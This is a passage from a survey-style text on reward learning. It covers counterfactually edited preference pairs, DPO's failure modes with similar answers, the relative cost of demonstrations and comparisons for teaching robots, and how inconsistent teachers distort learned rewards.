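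reWordBench contains RewardBench pairs with changes that should not matter, such as extra quotation marks, typing errors and paraphrases. The researchers had to recreate it from its published description. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but part of this lead comes from being more accurate to begin with. By the researchers' own measure, the changes reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

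The reward models also chose the best of several answers written by Gemma. When they chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a test with harmful requests, the chosen answer was harmful 39.4% of the time with Crome and 42.1% with the ordinary model. Choosing from more answers made harmful choices more common with every reward model. With only two answers, the rates were between 32% and 33%.

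Every kind of tie gave better results than training without ties. This makes sense because a perfectly edited pair has $\Delta S_j = 0$, so training on it does not directly reduce the network's weight on a spurious feature. Ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and ties between answers with matching substance did best on reWordBench.

Gemini's own knowledge may also have contributed. When the researchers used a weaker model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, to name the attributes and write the edits, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as evidence for the method itself, but the quality of the editor seems to matter about as much.

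### Improving the worse answer

Crome trains a reward model, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used edited pairs to train the language model directly. In their method, contrastive revision, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answers a question, and GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the preferred one.

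They made 32,000 such pairs and compared them with three other datasets based on the same questions. For the first, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo chose the better one. The second used UltraFeedback's existing ranked answers from various models. For the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch, so that answer had an equally strong author, but the contrast within each pair was not controlled.

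The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers. For each dataset, it gives the result with the best of five training methods and with DPO.

| Pairs | Best method, June 2024 test | Best method, August 2024 test | DPO, June | DPO, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | 7.7 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
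| Other models' answers, judged | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answers preferred | 2.5 | 5.1 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

These figures overstate how well all the methods work, because the researchers saved 18 versions during each training run and reported the best test score. Averaged over all 18 versions, the best gain with revisions was 2.9 points in June and 4.4 in August, still the highest of the four datasets.

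GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and last rows, so comparing these rows supports the case for close contrast. But the best method for the last row was simply training the model to imitate those answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, imitating GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers raised the score by 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for the best model trained on revisions. Training on judged pairs of Llama answers did better than either, raising the score by up to 7.6 points.

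The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests. On average, turning an original answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes, and 43% of the words found in either answer appeared in both. For two independent Llama answers, the overlap was almost as high, at 39%. In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on this pair therefore rewards the remark as well as the correction.

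### When the two answers are too alike

The poor June result with DPO points to a danger of close pairs. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, depends only on the gap between them. The loss is 0.05 when $r_w = 1.5$ and $r_l = -1.5$, but it is also 0.05 when $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -4$, where both answers have become less likely.

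*DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this partly to similarity. Two answers with mostly the same content tend to have similar probabilities, and DPO often widens the gap between them by lowering both. The model then favours answers that were not in the pair. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), these can even mean the opposite of the preferred answer, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less likely to refuse. Removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented this. The paper recommends using sufficiently distinct answers, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to use pairs that differ as little as possible.

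D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept the close pairs and changed the loss. Their most successful version with revisions, APO-zero, is

$$L = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l).$$

Its value is −0.64 when the preferred answer changes by 1.5 and the rejected answer by −1.5, but −0.25 when the changes are −1 and −4, so minimising it favours making the preferred answer more likely. This helps only if the preferred answer is better than what the model already writes. For weaker preferred answers, they recommend a version that lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected answer's more. A reward model such as Crome's avoids the problem, because giving one answer a lower score doesn't make any other answer more likely.

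### Who decides what counts as good?

In Crome, a language model chooses the attributes, writes the edits and checks them. A language model also produced the original rankings in UltraFeedback, although Srivastava and colleagues call them human preference data. So people have little direct influence on what the reward model learns.

The paper gives the example of a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter, and assigns format 15% of the total importance. Elsewhere, the paper uses formatting as a typical example of a spurious feature. Both can be right, since this user asked for a table, and Crome has the advantage that the list can change with the question. But the model also counts leaving out essential details as an improvement in conciseness, which few people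 would want to teach.

The preferred answer also contains a factual error. It says that clearing forests makes land reflect less sunlight, but cleared land usually reflects more. Crome keeps the original ranking and degrades the preferred answer, so a model trained on its pairs can learn that nonsense is worse than the error without learning that the error is wrong.

The main check on each edit is to prompt a language model to judge whether the intended attribute changed substantially and everything else stayed the same. In the example, nine of the ten edits pass. One of them makes the answer less clear by deleting the explanations of how each cause warms the planet, which also makes it less complete by the model's own list. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits may not isolate an attribute perfectly.

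Later work has similar difficulties with checking. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate edits for 50 pairs of answers, to avoid depending on a single judge, but one of them also wrote the edits. *DynaCF* (2026) tests a reward model by changing surface properties of the preferred answer, such as its formatting or tone, while keeping the substance. It then records how far the score gap moves and whether the preference flips. Someone still has to decide which properties count as surface properties.

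A fixed list of attributes is unlikely to be enough. *BiasReducer* (2026) found that the most useful attributes to edit differed between datasets and between reward models. Letting a model write its own criteria can also hurt its performance, as *C2* (2026) found with a reward model that reasoned before choosing. After training with examples of helpful and misleading criteria, an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as one given criteria by a model four times its size.

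### Pairs built from people's criticism

People can point out what is wrong with an answer and leave the rewriting to a model. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked four annotators to compare pairs of long answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and give reasons. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. Llama 3.1, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. This produced 1,303 small revisions of 277 answers, and each new version formed a pair with the one before it.

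Marking passages took little extra time, because the annotators had to read both answers closely anyway. They needed 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for ranking alone.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 on different kinds of pairs, and four people judged the results on 40 new prompts. Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, summarise these judgements. A lead of 169 points means winning about 73% of comparisons.

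| Training | Examples | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 277 | 1377 |
| Ordinary ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| A sample of the small steps | 277 | 1620 |
| All the small steps | 1,303 | 1634 |

The small steps beat ordinary pairs, though the margin is uncertain. The 95% interval for the lead is 4 to 247 points, which means winning between 51% and 81% of comparisons. No stronger model wrote the edits, so the improvement can't come from copying one, as it might in Crome or D'Oosterlinck's experiment. Training models to imitate the rewrites didn't improve them, and all the models trained on edits had gone through that stage first.

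However, the size of the difference within a pair hardly mattered, since small steps and complete rewrites did about equally well with 277 pairs each. The benefit seems to come from fixing what a person criticised, whether in one step or several. DPO sometimes failed badly on the small steps, and the results for edited pairs come from one of D'Oosterlinck's alternatives to DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues don't know whether the approach would improve much larger models.

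People can also write the edits. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), which drew on more than 7,000 annotators, one group criticised answers and another edited them to address the criticisms. The project used this material to train models to criticise and edit answers on request, so it doesn't test whether the edited pairs are better than ordinary ones.

### The same edit as a demonstration or a comparison

Users often correct a chatbot's draft for their own purposes, such as sending an email. A developer can treat the corrected text as a demonstration to imitate, or as the better answer in a pair with the original draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. A language model played the users, who had hidden preferences about style. Some users made complete edits, which satisfied all of their preferences, and others satisfied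 only a few at a time. The table shows how much users edited new drafts after training, relative to the drafts' length, so lower is better. In this test, all users made complete edits.

| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
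| Preferring it to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better than DPO for summaries with complete edits. DPO did better on both tasks with partly edited drafts, which are poor demonstrations but still better than the originals.

The paper's theory explains why imitation may fall short even with more data. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal answer, and let $D$ be the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones. Under the paper's assumptions, imitating the edits perfectly can still leave the model as far as $(1-\gamma)D$ from the ideal. If $D$ is 0.5, the remaining distance can be 0.1 for users with $\gamma = 0.8$ but 0.45 for users with $\gamma = 0.1$. DPO does not have this limit, but it needs pairs that cover the relevant kinds of answer.

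Combining the two methods worked by far the best for summaries, but for emails with partial edits it did no better than skipping the training. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring. They left a study with human users for later, so it is unknown how often real corrections are complete enough to imitate.

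## Do comparisons or demonstrations ask less of the teacher?

Most teachers have to choose beforehand between giving demonstrations and making comparisons. Someone with ten minutes can guide a robot's arm through a task a few times, or can watch pairs of the robot's own attempts and pick the better one in each pair. A user's correction to a chatbot's draft is an exception, because it can serve as a demonstration or as half of a comparison. A demonstration generally gives the learner more information than one comparison does, but it takes more skill and often more effort, so counting examples doesn't settle which method is easier for the teacher.

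### What one choice rules out

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along four paths, and its owner cares about two features. Path A has 2 of the first feature and 1 of the second, written (2, 1). The other paths are B (3, 0), C (0, 2) and D (1, 1). The owner wants more of both features, so both weights are positive, but the robot doesn't know which feature matters more. Doubling both weights wouldn't change any decision, so the robot only needs to learn their direction, an angle between 0 degrees, where only the first feature matters, and 90 degrees, where only the second does.

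If the owner demonstrates A, and the robot assumes A is the best of the four, the robot learns three comparisons at once. A is at least as good as B only if $2w_1 + w_2 \geq 3w_1$, which requires an angle of at least 45 degrees. A is at least as good as C only if $2w_1 + w_2 \geq 2w_2$, which requires an angle of at most 63.4 degrees. The comparison with D adds no constraint, because A has more of the first feature and just as much of the second.

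| What the owner tells the robot | Condition on the weights | Angles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | $w_2 \geq w_1$ | 45° to 90° |
| B is better than C | $3w_1 \geq 2w_2$ | 0° to 56.3° |
| A is the best of the four | $w_1 \leq w_2 \leq 2w_1$ | 45° to 63.4° |
| A is the best, and B is better than C | Both of the above | 45° to 56.3° |

Saying only that A is better than B removes half of the possible angles, while demonstrating A removes four fifths. (If weights could also be negative, the angles would fill a whole circle, and every comparison would remove exactly half of it.) The demonstration also settles two pairs that don't include A, because B and C both beat D at every angle that remains. Of the six pairs, only B against C is undecided, and the owner's answer would split the remaining range at 56.3 degrees.

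All this assumes that the owner weighed every option before choosing. Suppose the owner's true angle is 70 degrees, so that C is the best path, but the owner never thinks of C, or finds it too awkward to guide the arm that way, and shows A instead. The robot then places the angle between 45 and 63.4 degrees, ruling out the true value. A real arm has unlimited possible paths, and nobody considers them all. A comparison gives the robot less information, but the person judging sees both options.

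### Five queries or an unlimited number

The same geometry applies to larger problems. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow the possible weights further than unlimited demonstrations do. From a perfect demonstration, the robot learns that the path shown is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. Comparisons can provide all of that information and can also rank two inferior paths, such as B and C, or two paths with different starting points.

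In a test on a small grid with two features, however, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. For each budget, the researchers drew a hundred random sets of each kind of query and measured the share of possible weights that still fitted. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, because it amounts to comparing the chosen move with all the alternatives at each square along the route. Comparisons needed about 15 queries to come close and had not overtaken demonstrations at 20, so the advantage they have in the proof would appear only with larger budgets.

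The extra precision may also help little in the environment where the robot is taught. Once perfect demonstrations cover every starting point there, the demonstrated paths are the best ones under every reward that still fits the demonstrations. The remaining uncertainty matters when the robot moves to another environment, where A may not be available and it has to choose between B and C.

More teaching in one environment may never remove that uncertainty. If distance from the laptop and height always rise together on one table, as they did on the three ranked coffee paths, no number of demonstrations or comparisons there can separate the two. Larian and colleagues proved that some ambiguity always remains when another environment allows differences that the first one doesn't. They also generated 200 random layouts of a six-square grid and worked out what all the optimal demonstrations in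 each would reveal. The demonstrations determined the weights almost exactly in some layouts but left a wide range of possible weights in others.

They therefore wrote a program that picks the most informative environments first and then the most informative queries within them. They tried it on 50 versions of a grid world and 50 versions of a game in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Ten versions of each were kept for testing. With well-chosen queries, the learned rewards led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the test versions, whether the teacher used demonstrations or comparisons. Random queries of either kind led to worse behaviour. Random comparisons were especially uninformative in the lava game, because two random paths seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

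So choosing queries well mattered more than choosing between comparisons and demonstrations. Demonstrations still needed fewer environments than comparisons, with averages of 4.3 versus 6.3 in the grid world and 5.5 versus 7.5 in the lava game.

These results assume ideal conditions, though. The learner is given the features, the teacher never makes a mistake, and the program that picks the queries has access to the correct reward. Each demonstration also counts as one query, however many steps it contains.

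### Which pairs are worth comparing

Real teachers make mistakes, so a learner needs many comparisons to average them out, and how many depends on the pairs being compared. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identified two properties that govern how fast a learner improves.

The margin is the gap between the true scores of two cases. With a wide margin, the learner can misjudge the gap somewhat and still get the order right. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link all the cases the learner will later have to rank. If a teacher compares cup positions to the left of a laptop only with each other, and positions to the right only with each other, connectivity is zero, and a learner that scores each position separately can't tell how the two groups relate.

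For any threshold $k$, the share of new pairs that the learner orders correctly is, with high probability, at least

$$P(\text{margin} \geq k) - \frac{K}{k^2 \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity. $K$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the learner. For four separate items, spreading the questions evenly over all six pairs makes $\lambda$ 3.4 times as large as asking only about neighbours in a chain. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\lambda$ depends on the combination of features that varies least among the compared pairs. It is zero if some combination never varies, as on the table where distance and height always rise together.

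In tests with 16 artificial items, learners did poorly when the rejected items came almost entirely from the bottom of the ranking or almost entirely from the top. Both choices made connectivity low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee good results, and raising it didn't help when the margins were too small.

The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets of ranked answers, and tested all the models on UltraFeedback.

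| Training pairs | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but outperformed HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and so contain few comparisons between answers like those in the test. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on data like its own. The two measures don't fully explain the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF scored lower than HH-RLHF on both but performed about as well. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly when the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one, which is how contrastive revision makes its pairs.

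A teacher can widen the margins by choosing the best of several answers instead of the better of two. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same three researchers analysed datasets that pair the best of $N$ answers with a rejected one. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a separate random one. If there are many possible answers, the learned gap between two of them is then close to

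$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F_1}{F_2},$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the shares of all answers that each of them beats. For answers that beat 80% and 40% of the others, the gap is 0.69 with $N = 2$ and 4.85 with $N = 8$. But with a large $N$, nearly every preferred answer comes from the very top, so the data contain little about how middling answers compare, and connectivity falls. The researchers recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck. For a human teacher, though, one label isn't a fixed amount of work. Picking the best of eight long answers means reading all eight.

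### Four emails against 500 comparisons

In a small test with one person's writing, a few demonstrations worked better than hundreds of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method for adapting a language model to one person's style. One of the researchers supplied four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of answers written by Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training Mistral on the four demonstrations with DITTO gave better results than training it on all 500 pairs with DPO. The pairs were more useful when the answers came from a version of Mistral briefly trained on the demonstrations, but 500 of them still weren't enough to match DITTO.

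Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the original pairs failed because neither answer resembled what the person wanted. Picking the less generic of two generic emails shows little about how someone writes. The experiment had only one teacher, who had helped design the method and already had the ideal emails in mind, so the ratio of 4 to 500 may be very different for other people.

DITTO also turns the demonstrations into comparisons, so the model learns mostly from ranked pairs even though the person supplies only demonstrations. It first trains the model briefly to imitate the demonstrations, then has the model write answers to the same prompts. It treats each demonstration as better than each of these answers and trains on the pairs with DPO. With ten answers per prompt, four demonstrations make 40 pairs. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. In each batch, 70%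 of the pairs rank a demonstration above a current answer, 20% rank one above an older answer, and 10% rank a newer answer above an older one, on the assumption that the model has been improving.

In one study, 16 people, many of them doctoral students, each gave four demonstrations by writing emails or editing drafts from GPT-4, then judged new emails without knowing which method had produced them. Emails from DITTO, which converts demonstrations into comparisons, won 68.8% of their matchups, and emails from a model that only imitated the demonstrations won 55.5%. Putting the same demonstrations in GPT-4's prompt gave 51.6%, and letting people write their own instructions for GPT-4 gave 46.9%. The demonstrations were therefore useful even for plain imitation, but converting them into comparisons made them more useful.

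People had changed nearly half of the text in GPT-4's drafts, so the demonstrations took effort to produce. In a separate test on other people's emails and blog posts, most of the benefit came from the first three demonstrations. The adapted models lost some general skills and sometimes refused to write code, although switching the adaptation off for such requests solved this.

More recent evidence is less one-sided. In Misra and colleagues' 2026 tests on summaries with simulated users, imitation worked better when users corrected the summaries completely, but comparisons worked better when users corrected them only in part.

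### Perfect runs against ranked poor ones

Someone who writes well can produce four good emails with little effort. When nobody can do the task well, a teacher can rank poor attempts instead. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured how many ranked attempts it takes to replace perfect ones.

The experiment used 100 random grid worlds with four features. A standard method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, learned from perfect runs, while the paper's own method, Bayesian REX, learned from an equal number of random runs ranked by the true reward. Both methods estimate how probable each possible reward is instead of choosing one. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible, so lower is better. In the last two columns, each method learned from the other kind of run.

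| Number of runs | Perfect runs as demonstrations | Random runs, ranked | Random runs as demonstrations | Perfect runs, ranked above random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.779 | 3.512 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.421 | 3.319 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 2.791 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 3.078 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 3.158 | 0.034 |

Perfect demonstrations were far better than ranked random runs when there were two or five runs, but the ranked runs had caught up by ten. Ranking two runs gives only one comparison, while ranking five gives 10 and ranking ten gives 45, so each additional run adds more comparisons than the one before. The random runs were nearly worthless as demonstrations because the standard method assumes that the person was trying to do well.

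Equal numbers of runs don't require equal work from the teacher, however. A random run takes the teacher no effort to produce, but somebody has to rank it. Sorting ten runs by comparing two at a time can take 22 questions, even with the most efficient procedure. The researchers ranked the runs with the true reward function and had a program compute the perfect ones, so no person did either task.

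The last column shows a risk for methods like DITTO. Ranking perfect runs above random ones lost much of the information in the perfect runs, and going from 20 to 30 brought no improvement. Random runs are so bad that ranking a perfect run above them reveals little about the perfect run. DITTO's comparisons get harder as the model improves, which probably helps. When Shaikh and colleagues instead generated all the model's answers at the start, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

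### Counting examples, states or minutes

When the demonstrator is good, demonstrations usually require fewer examples than comparisons, but one example can be a single choice or a path with dozens of steps. Counting states instead can therefore give a different result. FERL learned a better reward from ten feature traces than its rival did from ten demonstrations, and the traces contained about half as many states. However, training on edited sentences often worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary ones.

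Few studies measure the teacher's time and effort for both comparisons and demonstrations. In the example with four paths, demonstrating A narrows the range of angles from 90 to 18.4 degrees, which is equivalent to halving it 2.3 times. A demonstration therefore saves time if it takes less than 2.3 times as long as a comparison that halves the range. On Larian and colleagues' grid, one demonstration did about as much as 15 random comparisons, so it would save time if it took less than about 15 times as long as one comparison.

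Demonstrations with a robot can be quick. In a 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, people took between 15 and 17 seconds on average to guide a robot arm across a table. To compare two movements of that length, a person watching one after the other would need about twice as long. Comparing written answers can take even longer. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study took about seven minutes to rank a pair of long answers.

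Demonstrating can be hard in ways that the time it takes doesn't show. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), each participant gave 25 demonstrations by steering an agent in a simple game and then made 25 comparisons. The game ran at six steps per second, and if the player didn't respond in time, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. A poor demonstration may therefore reveal more about the player's reflexes than about the goal. Comparisons don't require quick reactions because the robot has already produced both paths.

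Better tools can also help people teach more in the same time. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), Zhang, Carroll and colleagues showed people a map of possible states and let them label whole regions at once instead of making one comparison at a time. In a few simple simulated tasks, this produced much better agents for the same labelling time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes with a tool for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes with an ordinary tool for comparing pairs. The average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and the group tool produced the better behaviour in seven of ten sessions, but users found the pairwise tool easier to use. Both experiments tested only ways of making comparisons, so they don't establish whether a demonstration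 would have been quicker.

### Demonstrating first, then answering questions

A teacher can combine the two signals, using a demonstration to narrow the possibilities quickly and then answering a few selected questions to settle what it left open. After the owner has shown path A, for example, the robot would learn nothing new from five of the six possible comparisons, but comparing B and C would cut the remaining range nearly in half.

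DemPref, a method from *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), combines demonstrations with preference questions. In a comparison study, people used a keyboard to control a robot arm and taught it with both DemPref and inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated person.

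People rated the robot trained with DemPref as significantly better at the task and preferred that way of training it. They didn't find it significantly easier, even though controlling the arm was difficult. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer account of the work, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One also found it hard to tell what the questions were for.

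A robot that starts with demonstrations may become confident in the wrong weight if the person neglected a feature, and then waste its first questions correcting the mistake. Merker and colleagues' robot therefore looks for neglected features before it asks for more demonstrations. It checks whether a feature varies suspiciously widely by comparing the variation with that in simulations, where the features the demonstrator was trying to control are known. It leaves out features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task.

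In the study with twelve people, the robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, only asked for more demonstrations, or first carried out the path it currently rated best. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under all three conditions.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in the reward score | Workload rating | Seconds per demonstration | People who preferred it |
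|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Carried out its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation improved the reward, and that improvement depended on the reweighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. In practice, the robot would have no basis for applying that weighting in every condition, because it would have no information about what people had been paying attention to. After watching the robot's path, people often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

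The explanation did change how people moved the arm. Their demonstrations varied more in the features the robot had not mentioned, which suggests they stopped worrying about those. The new demonstrations are therefore useful only together with the old ones. Naming the feature didn't make teaching significantly easier or faster, since people still had to guide the same arm along much the same route. Opinions were also split, and one person who preferred to see the robot's path said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". The researchers chose the feature the robot named, so it was always correct, and the study doesn't show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

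In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 follow-up, the robot asks for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The researchers expect this to be less of a burden for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate a feature. Suppose someone has taught the robot to carry coffee while paying attention to the laptop but not to a person nearby. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it concluded about the person, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then picks the pair of paths it expects to learn most from. Because most of its remaining uncertainty is about the person, the two paths tend to differ in how close they come to the person. The robot also tells the teacher to focus on that feature.

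In simulation, correcting the robot's initial beliefs in this way improved the results by up to 30.8% over the standard method, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. However, the robot assumes that people follow its instructions exactly, so if someone rejects a path because it passes over the laptop, the robot will attribute the choice to the person standing nearby.

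## What goes wrong when teachers are inconsistent?

A teacher is inconsistent when no single ordering or concept could explain all the answers. This can happen when someone presses the wrong button, or when a family shares a robot and its members want different things. The harm often depends more on whether the wrong answers all err in the same direction than on how many there are.

| Kind of inconsistency | Example | What the learner tends to end up with |
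|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Pressing the wrong button | The right order, but only after more answers |
| Errors on near ties | Mistaking 29 cm for 30 cm | Roughly the right concept, blurred where cases are close |
| Cycles | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | No difference between the three |
| Drift | A stricter idea of "too close" in the morning than in the afternoon | A mixture of two concepts |
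| Sensitivity to wording | Judging the same request differently when it sounds more technical | A concept that depends partly on the wording |
| Several teachers | Half a family wants the cup carried high and half wants it low | A compromise that may suit nobody |

### Random slips and close calls

Suppose a teacher would choose path A over path B with probability $p$, but accidentally reverses a fraction $e$ of all answers. The learner then sees A win with probability

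$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If a fraction $e$ of the teacher's answers are flipped, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. Chance variation in an average of $n$ answers shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so the teacher has to give about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many answers to compensate. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of answers are flipped, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the answers carry no information, and above 50% the learner learns the opposite of the concept.

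A bound in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives the same ratio. If A should win 75% of the time, 30 answers are enough to get the order right with at least 95% probability. If 20% of the answers are flipped, A wins only 65% of the time, and the same guarantee requires 82 answers.

Slips also distort the spacing between cases, making very strong preferences look mild even though the order stays the same. With a Bradley-Terry gap of 3, the better case should win 95% of comparisons. If 20% of answers are flipped, it wins only 77%, and a learner that doesn't allow for slips will estimate the gap as 1.2. The same learner will estimate a true gap of 6 as 1.4, which is about the largest gap it can infer at that flip rate.

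Real teachers make more mistakes on close calls, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. These mistakes do little harm to the ranking, because confusing 29 cm with 30 cm misplaces a boundary by only a centimetre. But close calls can still waste a lot of the teacher's time, because a program that always asks about the pairs whose order is most uncertain will tend to pick pairs that the teacher can't tell apart either.

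### Errors that support one another

The arithmetic above works only if slips are independent. They are not independent in a feature trace, where the robot treats every earlier state as closer to the laptop than every later one. If the hand drifts back towards the laptop for 11 consecutive states of a 31-state trace, all 55 pairs within that stretch (11 × 10 / 2) are wrong, out of the trace's 465 pairs.

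Fifty-five is the minimum number of wrong pairs. Suppose the hand moves 1 cm per state, gets 14 cm away, drifts back to 4 cm and then moves out again to 10 cm. States from before the drift and from its beginning are farther out than many later states. In total, 172 of the 465 pairs (37%) are wrong.

Even the 55 wrong pairs do more damage than the same number of independent errors would. If a teacher flipped 12% of the pairs independently, the correct pairs around each flip would contradict it, and 1.7 times as much data would make up for the loss. The 55 pairs from the drift are all wrong in the same direction. They show closeness falling along that stretch when it really rises, and a neural network can fit them by learning the feature backwards there. Recording the same trace more finely would only add more wrong pairs. Correcting the error takes other traces through the same area, and even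 those fail if the teacher's hand drifts in the same place every time, for example because the arm is awkward to hold there. The novices who dragged a simulated arm with a mouse may well have had this problem, although the study didn't count backward stretches.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. Their teacher is a language model that labels answers in place of people. If a learner trusts it completely, the average squared error in each training step is

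$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $B$ is the teacher's systematic bias, $\sigma^2$ the random variation in a single label's contribution and $N$ the number of labels. With $B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error is 0.02 after 100 labels and 0.0101 after 10,000. It never falls below 0.01. A teacher who always favours longer answers has a bias of this kind. Such a teacher may not even seem inconsistent, since one fixed ordering could explain every answer.

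### Going round in circles

A single score per case cannot represent a cycle of preferences. For example, a person who compares three paths for the coffee cup in pairs, and always picks the one that is better in two respects out of three, can end up preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | A | B | C |
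| Speed | B | C | A |
| Keeping the cup level | C | A | B |

A beats B on distance and levelness, B beats C on distance and speed, and C beats A on speed and levelness. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that cycles generally arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

If a person prefers path A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes each of these choices 90% of the time, each path wins 90% of its comparisons with one of the other paths and 10% with the other. All three therefore have the same total number of wins. Bradley-Terry training chooses scores that predict these totals, so it gives the paths equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. It would give the same scores for someone with no preferences, even though this person has three firm ones, and repeating the questions doesn't help.

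Three people with perfectly consistent tastes can produce the same cycle. If one ranks only by distance, one only by speed and one only by levelness, their majority votes on each pair can form a cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that many ranking models treat cycles as noise.

### Asking the same person twice

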